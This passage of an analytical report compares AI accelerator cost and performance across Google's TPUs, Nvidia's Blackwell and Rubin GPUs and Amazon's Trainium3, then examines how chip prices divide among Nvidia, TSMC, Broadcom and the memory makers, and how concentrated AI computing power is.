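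### Ironwood against Blackwell

Ibarra and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 397B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on Ironwood and on two Blackwell GPUs, the B200 and the B300. All three chips used FP8, which stores each number in 8 bits. The published ratios imply the hourly costs in the table, and the costs at 20 tokens a second follow from them.

| Measure | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
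| Hourly cost to a buyer | $1.21 | $1.73 | $2.26 |
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 a second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Cost per million tokens at that speed | $0.036 | $0.054 | $0.070 |
| Average wait for the first token at that speed | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 a second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens, when a typical full answer takes 20 s | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

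At 100 tokens a second per user, Ironwood was about 19% cheaper than the B200 and 34% cheaper than the B300, even though each chip did less work. The costs imply about 1,860 tokens a second for each Ironwood chip, against 2,170 for the B200 and 2,270 for the B300. At 20 tokens a second per user, Ironwood had slightly higher throughput and delivered 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. The B200 was cheaper than Ironwood over a small part of the range, around a typical response time of 30 seconds.

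A different hourly cost can reverse the result. Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic pays $1.60 an hour to rent an Ironwood chip. At that rate, the same work at 100 tokens a second per user would cost about $0.24 per million tokens, more than the B200's $0.222. The comparison would be unfair because the B200 figure is for a company that owns the chip, but it is an easy mistake to make with published numbers.

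Nvidia's chips did better when customers used two techniques that Ironwood's public software or hardware lacked. One is to run the two phases of serving, reading the prompt and writing the answer, on separate chips. Reading mostly needs arithmetic and writing mostly needs fast memory, so engineers can tune a group of chips for each. Google had done this internally for years but had not finished the public version. With the phases on separate chips, a GB300 rack did about 30% more work per dollar than Ironwood at middling response times, though the two were close at the fastest and slowest. The comparison used Google's own cost for Ironwood, which is less than customers pay, so Ironwood would have been further behind for them.

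The other technique is FP4, which stores each number in 4 bits. This halves the data the chip has to move compared with FP8, but can make the model less accurate. Blackwell, unlike Ironwood, does FP4 arithmetic directly, and Nvidia kept its lead when its GPUs used this format. Ibarra and colleagues think the fair comparison is with both chips using FP8, but a buyer who finds the FP4 answers good enough has no reason to exclude the FP4 results.

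The September test covered one model, which Google's engineers had prepared carefully. Ibarra and colleagues describe hundreds of hours of work on TPU routines for Qwen3.5 and other models. One round of changes, tuned specifically for the benchmark, raised throughput by 13% when the chip was handling four requests at once. Nvidia also tunes its software for benchmarks, so the tuning was fair, but a customer with a different model would have to repeat some of the work. The hourly costs come from a cost model that SemiAnalysis built and sells to subscribers, not from contracts.

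A year earlier, in November 2025, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis got a very different result with ordinary public software. It found that Google's previous TPU did a fifth as much work per dollar as Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and colleagues objected that the serving software was only a couple of months old and that no major customer paid the list price of $2.70 an hour. Their objection is convincing for Anthropic, which writes its own software and negotiates its own prices. But a small company using the public software at the list price might well have got the result Artificial Analysis found.

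### Coding agents and Trainium3

SemiAnalysis has since moved to a more realistic benchmark called AgentX. SemiAnalysis says it replaces single requests of fixed length with traffic from coding agents, programs that use a model to do a job in many steps. The first dataset came from 393 sessions that users of Anthropic's Claude Code had shared. The typical request had about 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens, so a chip does well if it can store and reuse text it has already processed.

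*The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, November 2026) reported AgentX results for Ironwood on four models. By then, Google's public software could run the two phases of serving on separate chips. On Qwen3.5, Ironwood now beat the GB300 at every speed when both used FP8, and roughly matched a GB300 using FP4. On Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model, Ironwood was competitive with the GB300 rack and did 1.15 to 2.5 times as much work per dollar as Nvidia's other Blackwell systems and AMD's MI355X.

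Ironwood did less well on the other two models. On GLM-5.2, it did 1.2 to 2.7 times as much work per dollar as the B200, B300 and MI355X in FP8, but Nvidia's GPUs were cheaper in FP4. Shan and colleagues call it merely competitive on Meta's Muse Spark Open, but that may be the most informative of the four results, because the model was designed with GPUs in mind.

Nvidia responded to the first Qwen3.5 result by having engineers and AI agents work nights and weekends to improve its software. Nvidia's first new entry for the GB300 in FP4 was still 1.64 times worse per dollar than Ironwood across most of the curve. Shan and colleagues think Nvidia could regain a slight lead with more work, which suggests that a ranking of the two chips may last only a few weeks.

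Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results on November 25. The comparison used GLM in FP4 and estimated costs of $1.05 an hour for Trainium3 and $2.31 for the GB300, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026). *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Trainium3 did 1.98 times as much work per dollar as the GB300 at about 140 tokens a second per user, 2.28 times at about 250, and 2.01 times at about 350.

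Most of this lead comes from Trainium3's lower hourly cost. Multiplying 2.28 by $1.05 and dividing by $2.31 gives 1.04, so at its best point a Trainium3 chip did only 4% more work than a GB300 GPU. At 140 tokens a second per user, it did about 10% less. If Trainium3 cost $1.50 an hour instead of $1.05, its best lead would shrink from 2.28 times to 1.6. The $1.05 is an estimate of what a large cloud company pays to own the chip. Amazon's customers will pay a rental price instead, so they will save this much only if Amazon passes the saving on.

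Trainium3 was also slower to start answering. At peak performance, one request in ten took at least 4.5 seconds to produce its first token, compared with 1.8 seconds on the GB300. A person waiting for a reply would notice the difference, but it hardly matters for an agent that works unattended for an hour.

SemiAnalysis calls the Trainium3 figures a preview that may change. They are the best outside evidence on the chip so far, but not fully independent, because Amazon submitted the results and its engineers helped check SemiAnalysis's measurements of the hardware.

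### Vera Rubin and MLPerf

*AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) found that Trainium3 did more work per dollar than every other accelerator in the AgentX comparison except Vera Rubin. Faisal cites Nvidia's own figure that Rubin produces 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3. SemiAnalysis estimated in July that a Rubin GPU costs its owner $3.57 an hour. If that estimate still holds, each Rubin GPU would have to do about 11 times the work of a Trainium3 chip for Nvidia's figure to be right. Rubin is a far larger chip, but a claim of this size needs outside confirmation.

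Rubin's lead over Blackwell gives some idea of how much Nvidia's chips have improved. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compares early Rubin results from CoreWeave with SemiAnalysis's own July 2026 tests of Blackwell systems. CoreWeave, a neocloud, had run an older model, DeepSeek R1, on a pre-production rack. Output tokens cost about two-thirds as much on Rubin as on the GB200 at speeds of up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about a third as much at 200. SemiAnalysis had not checked CoreWeave's measurements.

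Nvidia advertises much larger gains. In August, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reported that Rubin did up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as the GB300 and cut the cost of a token by a factor of 35. Such ratios can become very large at speeds the older system can barely reach. When SemiAnalysis compared CoreWeave's Rubin results with its own GB300 tests, Rubin did about four times as much work per megawatt at 200 tokens a second per user. The ratio rose to 5.4 at 300 tokens a second, but only because the GB300 was close to failing at that speed.

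MLPerf, a set of public benchmarks run by the industry group MLCommons, is of limited help here because its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy, not how much the training costs. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Nvidia's was the only platform with results on every test in the November 2026 round, and that Rubin was up to twice as fast per GPU as the GB300. Using 1,024 Rubin GPUs instead of 256 cut the training time for DeepSeek-V3 from 16 minutes to about four, so very little speed was lost to communication. Koparkar compares Rubin only with Nvidia's previous generation. She lists Google Cloud among the partners that submitted results using Nvidia's hardware.

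A newer set of tests, MLPerf Endpoints, measures work per watt and checks that agents still complete their tasks. Nvidia reported that Rubin did more than ten times as much work per watt as the GB300 on Kimi K3, though MLCommons had not yet verified the Rubin result. The GB300 system served 48 requests on 48 GPUs, while the Rubin system served 1,024 requests on 32. The light load on the GB300 system suggests that it was near its limit or poorly tuned, and better software could narrow the gap considerably.

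Google's closest competitor to Rubin is the TPU 8i, which does FP4 arithmetic directly and has three times as much on-chip memory as Ironwood. Google also changed its network so that a message crosses at most about seven links in a group of roughly a thousand chips, down from 16. Ibarra and colleagues forecast that the TPU 8i will be competitive with Rubin.

### Models trained on custom chips

Nearly all the cost tests concern inference. The best evidence that custom chips can handle training is the models that labs have trained on them. Google trained Gemini 3 and every earlier version of Gemini entirely on TPUs. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on several kinds of hardware, including TPUs. Patel and colleagues considered Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5 the two best models in the world in November 2025, and wrote that most of the hardware used to train and run them was TPUs and Trainium chips.

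These models show that a lab can complete a frontier training run on TPUs, but neither company has published the cost, so it is unclear whether the lab paid less than it would have on GPUs. Anthropic's use of TPUs is still informative because it can also use Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, and it uses its TPUs mainly for training.

Trainium has a more limited record. Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 to answer users' requests and to produce rollouts, the practice attempts from which a model learns in reinforcement learning. Producing rollouts is part of training, but the chip does the same kind of work as in inference. Trainium has been less suitable for research because researchers constantly try new model designs and need software that supports a wide range of operations, while a model in service changes slowly (Chen and Patel, 2026, *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*).

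### The cost of moving software

A custom chip saves a lab money only if the saving on hardware covers the cost of moving the lab's programs to it. For TPUs, this move used to involve TorchAX, a program that converted each PyTorch operation into JAX, Google's own framework. The extra layer caused many problems. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) describes the replacement that Google and Meta released on October 20, 2026.

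A programmer using TorchTPU moves data to the chip by writing "tpu" instead of "cuda", and PyTorch sends each operation directly to Google's software. The programmer can run the program one operation at a time to find errors, then compile all of it with Google's compiler to make it faster. According to InfoQ's *Google and Meta Open-Source TorchTPU to Bring Native PyTorch Support* (2026), most programs need only minimal changes.

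Some models that run on a TPU still need a changed design or specially written routines to use the chip well, according to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026). Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a model whose dimensions suit the TPU takes weeks of tuning, while one that leaves much of the chip's array empty needs new routines before it matches a GPU. They think it makes sense for Google to start with models that fit well. If Google has done so, the early benchmarks overstate how well the TPU runs models in general.

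Amazon released a public test version of its equivalent, TorchNeuron, on the same day. Chen and Patel used it on Trainium3 racks for a couple of weeks and liked it, but they ran into a few bugs and judged it "nowhere close" to CUDA in maturity. They liked Amazon's tool for finding why a program is slow better than Nvidia's and AMD's.

Staying with Nvidia also takes engineers' time. Routines tuned for Hopper did not run on Blackwell, so engineers had to rewrite them. Rubin can run Blackwell's routines, but engineers will have to adjust them to get full speed. Ibarra and colleagues expect Feynman, the generation after Rubin, to require another large rewrite. Switching to another chip adds less work for a lab that already has to rewrite its routines, so Nvidia's customers may be easiest to win over when Feynman arrives.

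AI agents are making chip software cheaper to develop for everyone. Chen and Patel credit the agents with speeding up Amazon's software, and Nvidia used them to answer Google's benchmark results. Agents probably help Google and Amazon more than Nvidia, because those two have more software left to write.

### A test that would settle the question

A fair test would compare the newest chips on each side, Rubin against the TPU 8i and the latest Trainium. It would use perhaps ten models, including several designed for GPUs. The testers would keep some models secret until each company had finished its general tuning, then give each the same few weeks to adapt to them. This would measure both the hardware and the effort of moving a new model to it.

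The testers would also need to set a minimum answer quality and let each company choose its number format. The dispute over FP4 would then largely disappear, because a chip that made more mistakes would have to repeat more work. The cost of a completed task is the cost of one attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose an attempt costs 20 cents on one chip and succeeds 80% of the time, while on another it costs 18 cents and succeeds 70% of the time. A completed task then costs 25 cents on the first chip and 25.7 cents on the second, so the second is slightly more expensive to use even though each attempt costs less.

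AgentX already supplies realistic work, and MLPerf Endpoints checks whether agents finish it correctly, but neither includes the prices customers actually pay. A test using real contract prices would have to compare purchases with purchases and rentals with rentals, because mixing the two can reverse the result. A training test would have to use several thousand chips of each kind to train the same large model to the same accuracy, and include the cost of breakdowns and idle time.

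If Rubin won such a test at full price, buyers would have little reason to switch to save money, however much of that price was Nvidia's profit. If it won only after a discount, competition from Google and Amazon would still have saved Nvidia's customers money, including those who never bought a custom chip.

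## How the price of an accelerator divides among the firms behind it

The three views also disagree about which firms keep the money spent on accelerators. A company that buys an Nvidia GPU pays Nvidia, which pays TSMC, a memory maker and many smaller suppliers, and each keeps some profit. In 2025 Nvidia kept most of the price of each chip. Since then, memory makers' profits have grown faster than Nvidia's, although much of that growth came from memory for other products.

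### One Nvidia B200

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* divides the cost of a Blackwell-generation GPU as follows.

| Part of the cost | Estimate | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Two logic dies | $900 | TSMC |
| 192 gigabytes of HBM | $2,900 | Memory maker |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | TSMC |
| Dies and memory lost in faulty packages | $1,000 | TSMC and memory maker |
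| Power parts, board, assembly and testing | $500 | Various suppliers |
| Total | $6,400 | |

Press reports put the price at $30,000 to $40,000. Nvidia's gross profit is $23,600 at the lower price, a margin of 79%, and $33,600 at the higher price, a margin of 84%.

Epoch AI built the estimate from public reports and analysts' figures, because neither Nvidia nor its suppliers publish these costs. Epoch AI assumed that TSMC charges $17,000 for a wafer and that about 60% of the dies on it work. Roughly 65 dies of this size fit on a wafer, so a working die costs about $436 and a pair $872. For packaging, Epoch AI estimated Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging revenue and divided it by the number of Blackwell chips.

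The least certain cost is the $1,000 for faulty packages. If a package fails its test, the dies and memory inside cannot be reused, so the good chips must cover their cost. Each package contains $3,800 of dies and memory. If a fraction y of packages work, the loss for each good chip is $3,800/y − $3,800. That comes to about $420 if 90% work and $1,700 if 69% do, the two ends of Epoch AI's range. Even in the worse case, Nvidia's margin would be 76% at the lowest reported price.

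The suppliers also have to cover their own costs from what they are paid. If the losses are split in proportion to the value of the parts, TSMC receives about $2,240 per B200 and the memory maker about $3,660. In autumn 2025, TSMC's operating margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs and overheads such as research and salaries, was about 51%, and SK Hynix's was about 47%. At those margins, the two suppliers would earn a combined $2,800 or so per chip. At a price of $35,000, Nvidia would earn about $25,000 after its own overheads, or nine-tenths of the three companies' combined profit.

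Nvidia's company-wide margin is lower, at 74.8% in the latest quarter. Most of its Blackwell revenue comes from servers and racks, and Epoch AI thinks Nvidia earns a lower margin on their other parts than on the GPUs. For example, if a $35,000 GPU with an 82% margin is sold with $15,000 of other equipment at a 58% margin, the margin on the whole order is just under 75%.

### What dearer memory does to Nvidia's margin

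Epoch AI priced the B200's memory at $14 to $17 per gigabyte, probably before most of the price rises of 2026. Each increase of $1 per gigabyte adds $192 to the cost of the memory in one chip, and about $240 to the cost of a working chip once faulty packages are counted.

If memory doubled in price, a B200 would cost about $3,700 more to make, or about $10,100 in total. Nvidia could keep its price at $35,000 and accept a margin of 71%. It could also add the $3,700 to the price and earn the same $28,600 per chip, but its margin would still fall to 74%. To keep its original margin of 82%, it would have to charge about $55,000. A lower margin therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Nvidia earns less on each chip.

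Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter that ends in January 2027, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of its regulatory filing. It expects revenue to rise to about $130 billion, partly because the quarter has an extra week. Gross profit would stay at about $6.6 billion a week while weekly direct costs would rise by about 18% from the previous quarter, so Nvidia's suppliers would receive all of the growth in its weekly revenue. The forecast may be cautious, because Nvidia had predicted $108 billion for the previous quarter and took in $115.8 billion.

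HBM makers will charge more in 2027. SK Hynix has agreed 2027 HBM prices and volumes with its main customers and expects the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary memory to narrow (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*, iNews24). This suggests that ordinary memory is now more profitable than HBM and that AI chip designers have not yet paid the full price increase. Micron also expects the gap to narrow and has sold most of its 2027 HBM at much higher prices.

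### One Google TPU

Dividing the price of Google's Ironwood chip in the same way requires more assumptions. Ironwood has the same amount of HBM as the B200 and also uses two large dies, so we assume it also costs $6,400 to make. Google buys it through Broadcom, which adds its profit to that cost.

Broadcom (2026) does not report a separate margin for custom accelerators, but its results allow a rough estimate. In the quarter that ended on August 2, it had revenue of $29.6 billion and an adjusted gross profit of $22.2 billion, before the cost of share awards to staff and some costs of past acquisitions. Software brought in $8.8 billion of the revenue. Even if the software had cost nothing to provide, Broadcom would have made a gross profit of $13.4 billion on $20.8 billion of chip sales, a margin of 64%. Its margin may be lower on a TPU than on its other chips, because much of a TPU's price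 pays for memory that Broadcom buys from another company.

SemiAnalysis estimates that over five years an Ironwood chip costs Google about $45,100 ($1.03 an hour) and Anthropic pays about $70,100 to rent one ($1.60 an hour). The table shows how that rent divides under two assumed margins for Broadcom.

| Part of five years' rent | If Broadcom earns 50% | If Broadcom earns 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chip | $6,400 | $6,400 |
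| Broadcom's gross profit | $6,400 | $11,900 |
| Google's other costs, such as servers, power and buildings | $32,300 | $26,800 |
| Google's profit | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Total | $70,100 | $70,100 |

Google keeps about 36% of the rent in both cases. Its $25,000 is close to Nvidia's gross profit on a B200, but Google has to house and run the chip for five years to earn it, while Nvidia is usually paid on delivery. The two hourly figures were published ten months apart, so the profit is approximate.

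Google earns much less when it sells the chip. The buyer's cost is about $1.21 an hour, 18 cents more than Google's. If Google keeps all of that difference, it earns about $7,900 over five years, which may be less than Broadcom earns.

### Five companies' accounts

The next table compares the latest quarterly results of five companies. The figures for Nvidia, Broadcom and SK hynix (2026) come from their own announcements. Those for Micron and TSMC come from two more iNews24 reports, *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026) and *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars, with SK hynix's won converted at the October 2026 exchange rate.

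| Company, quarter ending in 2026 | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating profit | Operating profit a year earlier | AI-related revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, October | 115.8 | 74.8% | 77.5 | 36.0 | 107.6 (data centres) |
| SK Hynix, September | 78.9 | at least 79.7% | 62.8 | 8.6 | – |
| Micron, August | 54.2 | 87.0% (adjusted) | 43.8 | 3.7 | 34.3 (data centres) |
| TSMC, September | 46.7 | 66.4% | 27.4 | 16.7 | – |
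| Broadcom, August | 29.6 | 69.1% | 16.0 | 5.9 | 16.7 (AI chips) |

SK Hynix's gross margin must be at least 79.7%, its operating margin, since overheads can only reduce profit. Micron's data-centre figure combines two divisions and includes ordinary server memory. SK Hynix and TSMC do not report AI separately in their headline results.

In the latest quarters, the five companies earned about $227 billion in operating profit, up from about $71 billion a year earlier. Nvidia's share fell from 51% to 34%, while the combined share of the two memory makers, SK Hynix and Micron, rose from 17% to 47%. Nvidia's profit more than doubled, but Micron's rose twelvefold.

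Much of the memory makers' profit has little to do with accelerators. Nvidia's direct costs in its latest quarter were about $29 billion, which is roughly what its suppliers together received for the products it sold. SK Hynix's revenue alone was 2.7 times that. If 63% of Nvidia's direct costs had gone to memory, and the memory makers had kept 80% of that as profit, they would have earned about $15 billion from Nvidia, a fifth of what Nvidia earned. This estimate is probably too high, because much of Nvidia's cost is for other parts of the rack.

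People who buy phones and PCs are therefore paying for part of the memory boom. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports a margin even higher than Micron's company-wide gross margin. HBM takes up more factory space per gigabyte than ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less room for everything else. Data centres also buy a great deal of ordinary memory for their servers. Demand for AI can therefore raise a memory maker's profit on products that aren't used with accelerators.

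Cloud companies' accounts contain less information about AI chips because Amazon, Google and Microsoft report profits for whole cloud divisions, which also rent out general-purpose computers and Nvidia's GPUs and sell storage and software. A cloud company that uses its own chip also spends less on equipment, so the benefit reaches its profits gradually over the life of the chip.

Broadcom's results allow a rough estimate of that saving. Excluding networking, its AI revenue is about $10 billion a quarter, nearly all from custom accelerators. If every dollar spent on them saved a dollar on GPUs, the buyers saved about $10 billion a quarter, equal to about 13% of Nvidia's latest operating profit. Amazon's saving would add to this, because it does not buy Trainium from Broadcom.

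### Why scarce parts earn the most

An accelerator needs logic dies, memory and packaging to work. If one of these is scarce, designers compete to buy it, and its maker can raise the price until some designers drop out.

Suppose, using invented figures, that memory makers can supply enough memory for only a million accelerators this year. Nvidia could use all of it and would earn $30,000 on each chip before paying for the memory. A rival with a weaker chip would earn $12,000. If the two bid against each other, the price of memory for one chip rises to just over $12,000, and the rival drops out. The memory maker can charge that much because memory is scarce, and Nvidia keeps nearly $18,000 per chip because its chip is hard to match.

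If the rival improves its chip enough that it could earn $25,000, the same bidding raises the price of memory to just over $25,000 and leaves Nvidia with less than $5,000. As long as memory is short, a better TPU could therefore take profit from Nvidia without giving it to Google. If memory were plentiful, the two designers would compete for customers instead, and buyers would pay less.

Real memory prices are far lower than this because designers buy under contracts signed well in advance. Nvidia is also a very large customer, whose share of the world's HBM rose from about 45% at the start of 2024 to more than 75% by the end of 2025. But memory makers can use the same factory space for ordinary memory, so HBM buyers have to offer roughly what that space would otherwise earn. This is one reason HBM prices are now rising.

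The same argument explains why TSMC's profits have grown more slowly than the memory makers'. TSMC is very hard to replace because it has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips. But Epoch AI found that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of advanced logic production, compared with more than 90% of both HBM and CoWoS packaging. Extra wafers were therefore easier to get than extra HBM, which required new factories.

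Almost all HBM and CoWoS capacity exists to serve AI chips, so their designers would use most of it even if supply were plentiful. Their high share therefore does not prove a shortage, and prices and waiting times are better evidence. TSMC eased the packaging shortage by adding capacity during 2025, and the four designers' share of CoWoS later fell to 80–85%, according to Epoch AI.

TSMC could probably charge AI customers more. If it doubled its prices for the B200, the chip would cost about $2,240 more to make, only 6% of a $35,000 price. TSMC's gross margin rose 6.9 percentage points in a year but slipped 1.3 points in the latest quarter, according to 黃 (2026), *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*, a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

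Broadcom is easier to replace than TSMC, at least for large customers such as Google, which has brought in other design partners. Broadcom's adjusted gross margin fell from 78% to 75% in the year to August 2026, partly because chips made up more of its sales and software less. Its operating profit still nearly tripled.

### Memory's growing share of the cost

Memory rose from 52% of the four designers' spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Packaging fell from 19% to 15%, and logic stayed at about 13% or 14%. Total spending grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

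Memory's share probably rose, although the estimates are rough. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, its share was between 48% and 56% at the start and between 60% and 67% at the end. If all the other costs are also wrong in the opposite direction, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73%, which overlap.

Designers bought more memory in this period largely because each chip needed more. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes, the B200 has 192 and the later B300 has 288. This raised the memory makers' sales even without higher prices. In 2026 prices rose as well. Higher prices raise profit much more than higher volume does, because a memory maker keeps nearly all of a price increase. If a gigabyte costs $8 to make and sells for $15, the profit is $7. Selling twice as many gigabytes doubles the total profit, but doubling the price raises the profit on each gigabyte to $22, more than three times as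 much.

Micron's results show how recently this happened. Micron's *Record results and outlook reflect strategic value of memory in AI era* (2026) reports that revenue rose from $13.6 billion in the quarter that ended in November 2025 to $23.9 billion in the next. Two quarters later, it was $54.2 billion. SK Hynix earned nearly half of its operating profit for the first nine months of 2026 from July to September.

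### What is scarce in late 2026

Memory is the clearest shortage. SK Hynix told investors on its October earnings call that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply and that its HBM and ordinary memory were in effect sold out through 2029 (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, Wallstreetcn). Part of that demand is still under negotiation. Signed long-term agreements with 14 customers cover just over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028.

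These agreements usually last five years and set a range within which prices can move. Customers pay deposits to show that they will place the orders. Some have asked for longer terms, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. Customers have also reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the lithography machines in them.

Another sign of shortage is that some customers, including Nvidia according to press reports, are choosing shorter stacks of HBM. The same 96 memory dies can make eight stacks of 12 or 12 stacks of eight. If each accelerator needs eight stacks, the shorter stacks are enough for 1.5 accelerators instead of one, though each has a third less memory. SK Hynix expects the higher capacity of its next generation of dies to make up much of that loss.

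Advanced logic may be the next bottleneck. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's Ironwood and Amazon's Trainium3 all use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and Epoch AI expects capacity for such advanced processes to become a more serious limit over the next few years. Amazon already expects trouble getting enough of it for Trainium. If AI chips take up much more of TSMC's output, their designers will no longer be able to expand just by outbidding phone makers, and TSMC will have more reason to raise its prices.

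SK Hynix forecasts that the memory shortage will continue through 2030 (Nam, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, 2026), and Micron expects supply to tighten further in 2027 and 2028 (Evertiq, *Memory boom*, 2026). Both companies benefit if customers believe these forecasts and sign long contracts at high prices. Epoch AI, which sells no memory, forecasts a shortage only through 2027.

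Memory booms have long ended in collapses, because makers build factories when prices are high and all the new output arrives together. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, suggests that long-term agreements are replacing this pattern for now. The agreements should soften a fall, but prices can still move within the agreed ranges, and nearly half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028 was outside signed agreements in October. The company plans to put up factory buildings early and install machines only as demand requires. Samsung, its main rival, could add supply faster. The research firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in HBM sales in the third quarter of 2026.

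### Which view the accounts support

The accounts for 2024 and 2025 support the view that Nvidia keeps most of the profit. The four leading designers together spent about $52 billion on chip components in 2025, less than a quarter of Nvidia's $215.9 billion revenue in nearly the same 12 months, so Nvidia's suppliers could not have earned as much from its chips as Nvidia did, however high their margins.

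In 2026, Nvidia still earns more than any of its suppliers, and far more than they do from each of its accelerators. But most of the increase in the five companies' profits went to memory makers, and Nvidia's forecast suggests that higher component costs have begun to reduce its margin. This supports the view that suppliers profit whoever designs the chip, though memory makers have gained the most, not design partners such as Broadcom. The evidence covers a short period, since most of the rise in memory profits happened within a year.

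The case for cloud companies is harder to judge from these accounts. The estimated saving of $10 billion a quarter is large but much smaller than Nvidia's profit. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers rose about 71% in the year to October 2026, to $60.1 billion, while its sales to smaller clouds, industrial firms and other businesses rose 195%. Hyperscalers may be buying fewer GPUs than they would without their own chips, or neoclouds may be growing faster because they started from a smaller base.

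Results for 2027 should be more informative because the new HBM contracts will then affect both GPUs and custom chips. If Nvidia raises its prices enough to keep its profit per chip, its customers will pay for the more expensive memory; if it can't, the memory makers will have taken some of its profit. Google and Amazon will also pay more for memory, and because their chips cost less, the same dollar increase will raise their costs by a larger percentage. They will gain from Nvidia's higher prices only if those prices rise by more than the cost of their own chips.

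## How concentrated computing power is

A few companies control most AI chips, and the dispute over power in AI starts there. At the end of 2025, chips designed by Nvidia provided about 65% of the world's AI computing power. Five hyperscalers owned 71% of that computing power, and five leading developers probably used less than half. TSMC had manufactured nearly all of the chips. Custom chips change these shares in different ways. When Google installs TPUs instead of GPUs, Nvidia's share of design falls, but Google's share of ownership may rise because it can afford more chips. TSMC manufactures both kinds of chip.

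### Designers

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many AI chips each designer has supplied and converts them into H100-equivalents. By this measure, Nvidia had about 65% of cumulative computing power at the end of 2025, and Google's TPUs had 18%. Nvidia's measured share was 100% in early 2022, but the real drop was smaller because the data exclude TPUs before 2023 and other designers' chips before 2024.

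This problem does not affect the figures for 2025 alone. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU fleet grew from about 0.9 million H100-equivalents to 3.7 million that year. The fleet grew fourfold while the world total roughly tripled, so Google's share must have risen by four or five percentage points.

Google seems to have taken market share mostly from the smaller designers at first. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of sales in the last quarter of 2025, shows Nvidia with 65.5%, no lower than its cumulative share. Google had 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and the Chinese company Huawei 3%.

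TPU sales have since grown quickly. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. Together they had twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments, and more than half that of Google's whole TPU fleet at the end of 2025. If total sales of computing power kept growing at their recent rate of 2.5 times a year, TPUs made up about a quarter of the computing power sold in those three months.

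Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares. One firm with the whole market gives an index of 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms give 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so one firm with 60% of the market adds 3,600 to the index, while six firms with 10% each together add 600. In their 2023 merger guidelines, American antitrust agencies called a market with an index above 1,800 highly concentrated.

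Among chip designers at the end of 2025, Nvidia's 65% share adds 65² = 4,225 to the index and Google's 18% adds 18² = 324. The other 17% adds almost nothing if it is split among many tiny firms and 17² = 289 if it belongs to one, so the index lies between 4,549 and 4,838. Dividing the 17% among AMD, Amazon and Huawei in proportion to their latest sales gives about 4,650, which is slightly less concentrated than a market split equally between two firms.

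The same calculation for the last quarter of 2025 alone gives an index of about 4,820. This is slightly higher because Google had a larger share of new sales than of the total, while the smaller designers had a smaller one. The higher index does not necessarily mean less competition, because one strong rival may restrain Nvidia's prices more than several weak ones.

These shares are estimates, because designers rarely publish how many chips they sell. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides revenue from each generation by an estimated average price. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI's method gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Correcting both errors would add roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents and raise Nvidia's share by only one or two percentage points. For TPUs, Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's revenue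 and estimates the price from component costs and Broadcom's margin. It is least confident in its Amazon figures.

The choice of unit may matter more than these errors. An H100-equivalent measures a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so an Ironwood chip counts as 2.3 H100s regardless of how much of that speed its owner's software reaches. SemiAnalysis assumed that Anthropic's TPUs reach 40% of peak speed, compared with 30% for other chips. If every TPU had that advantage, Google's share of useful computing power would be about 23% instead of 18%.

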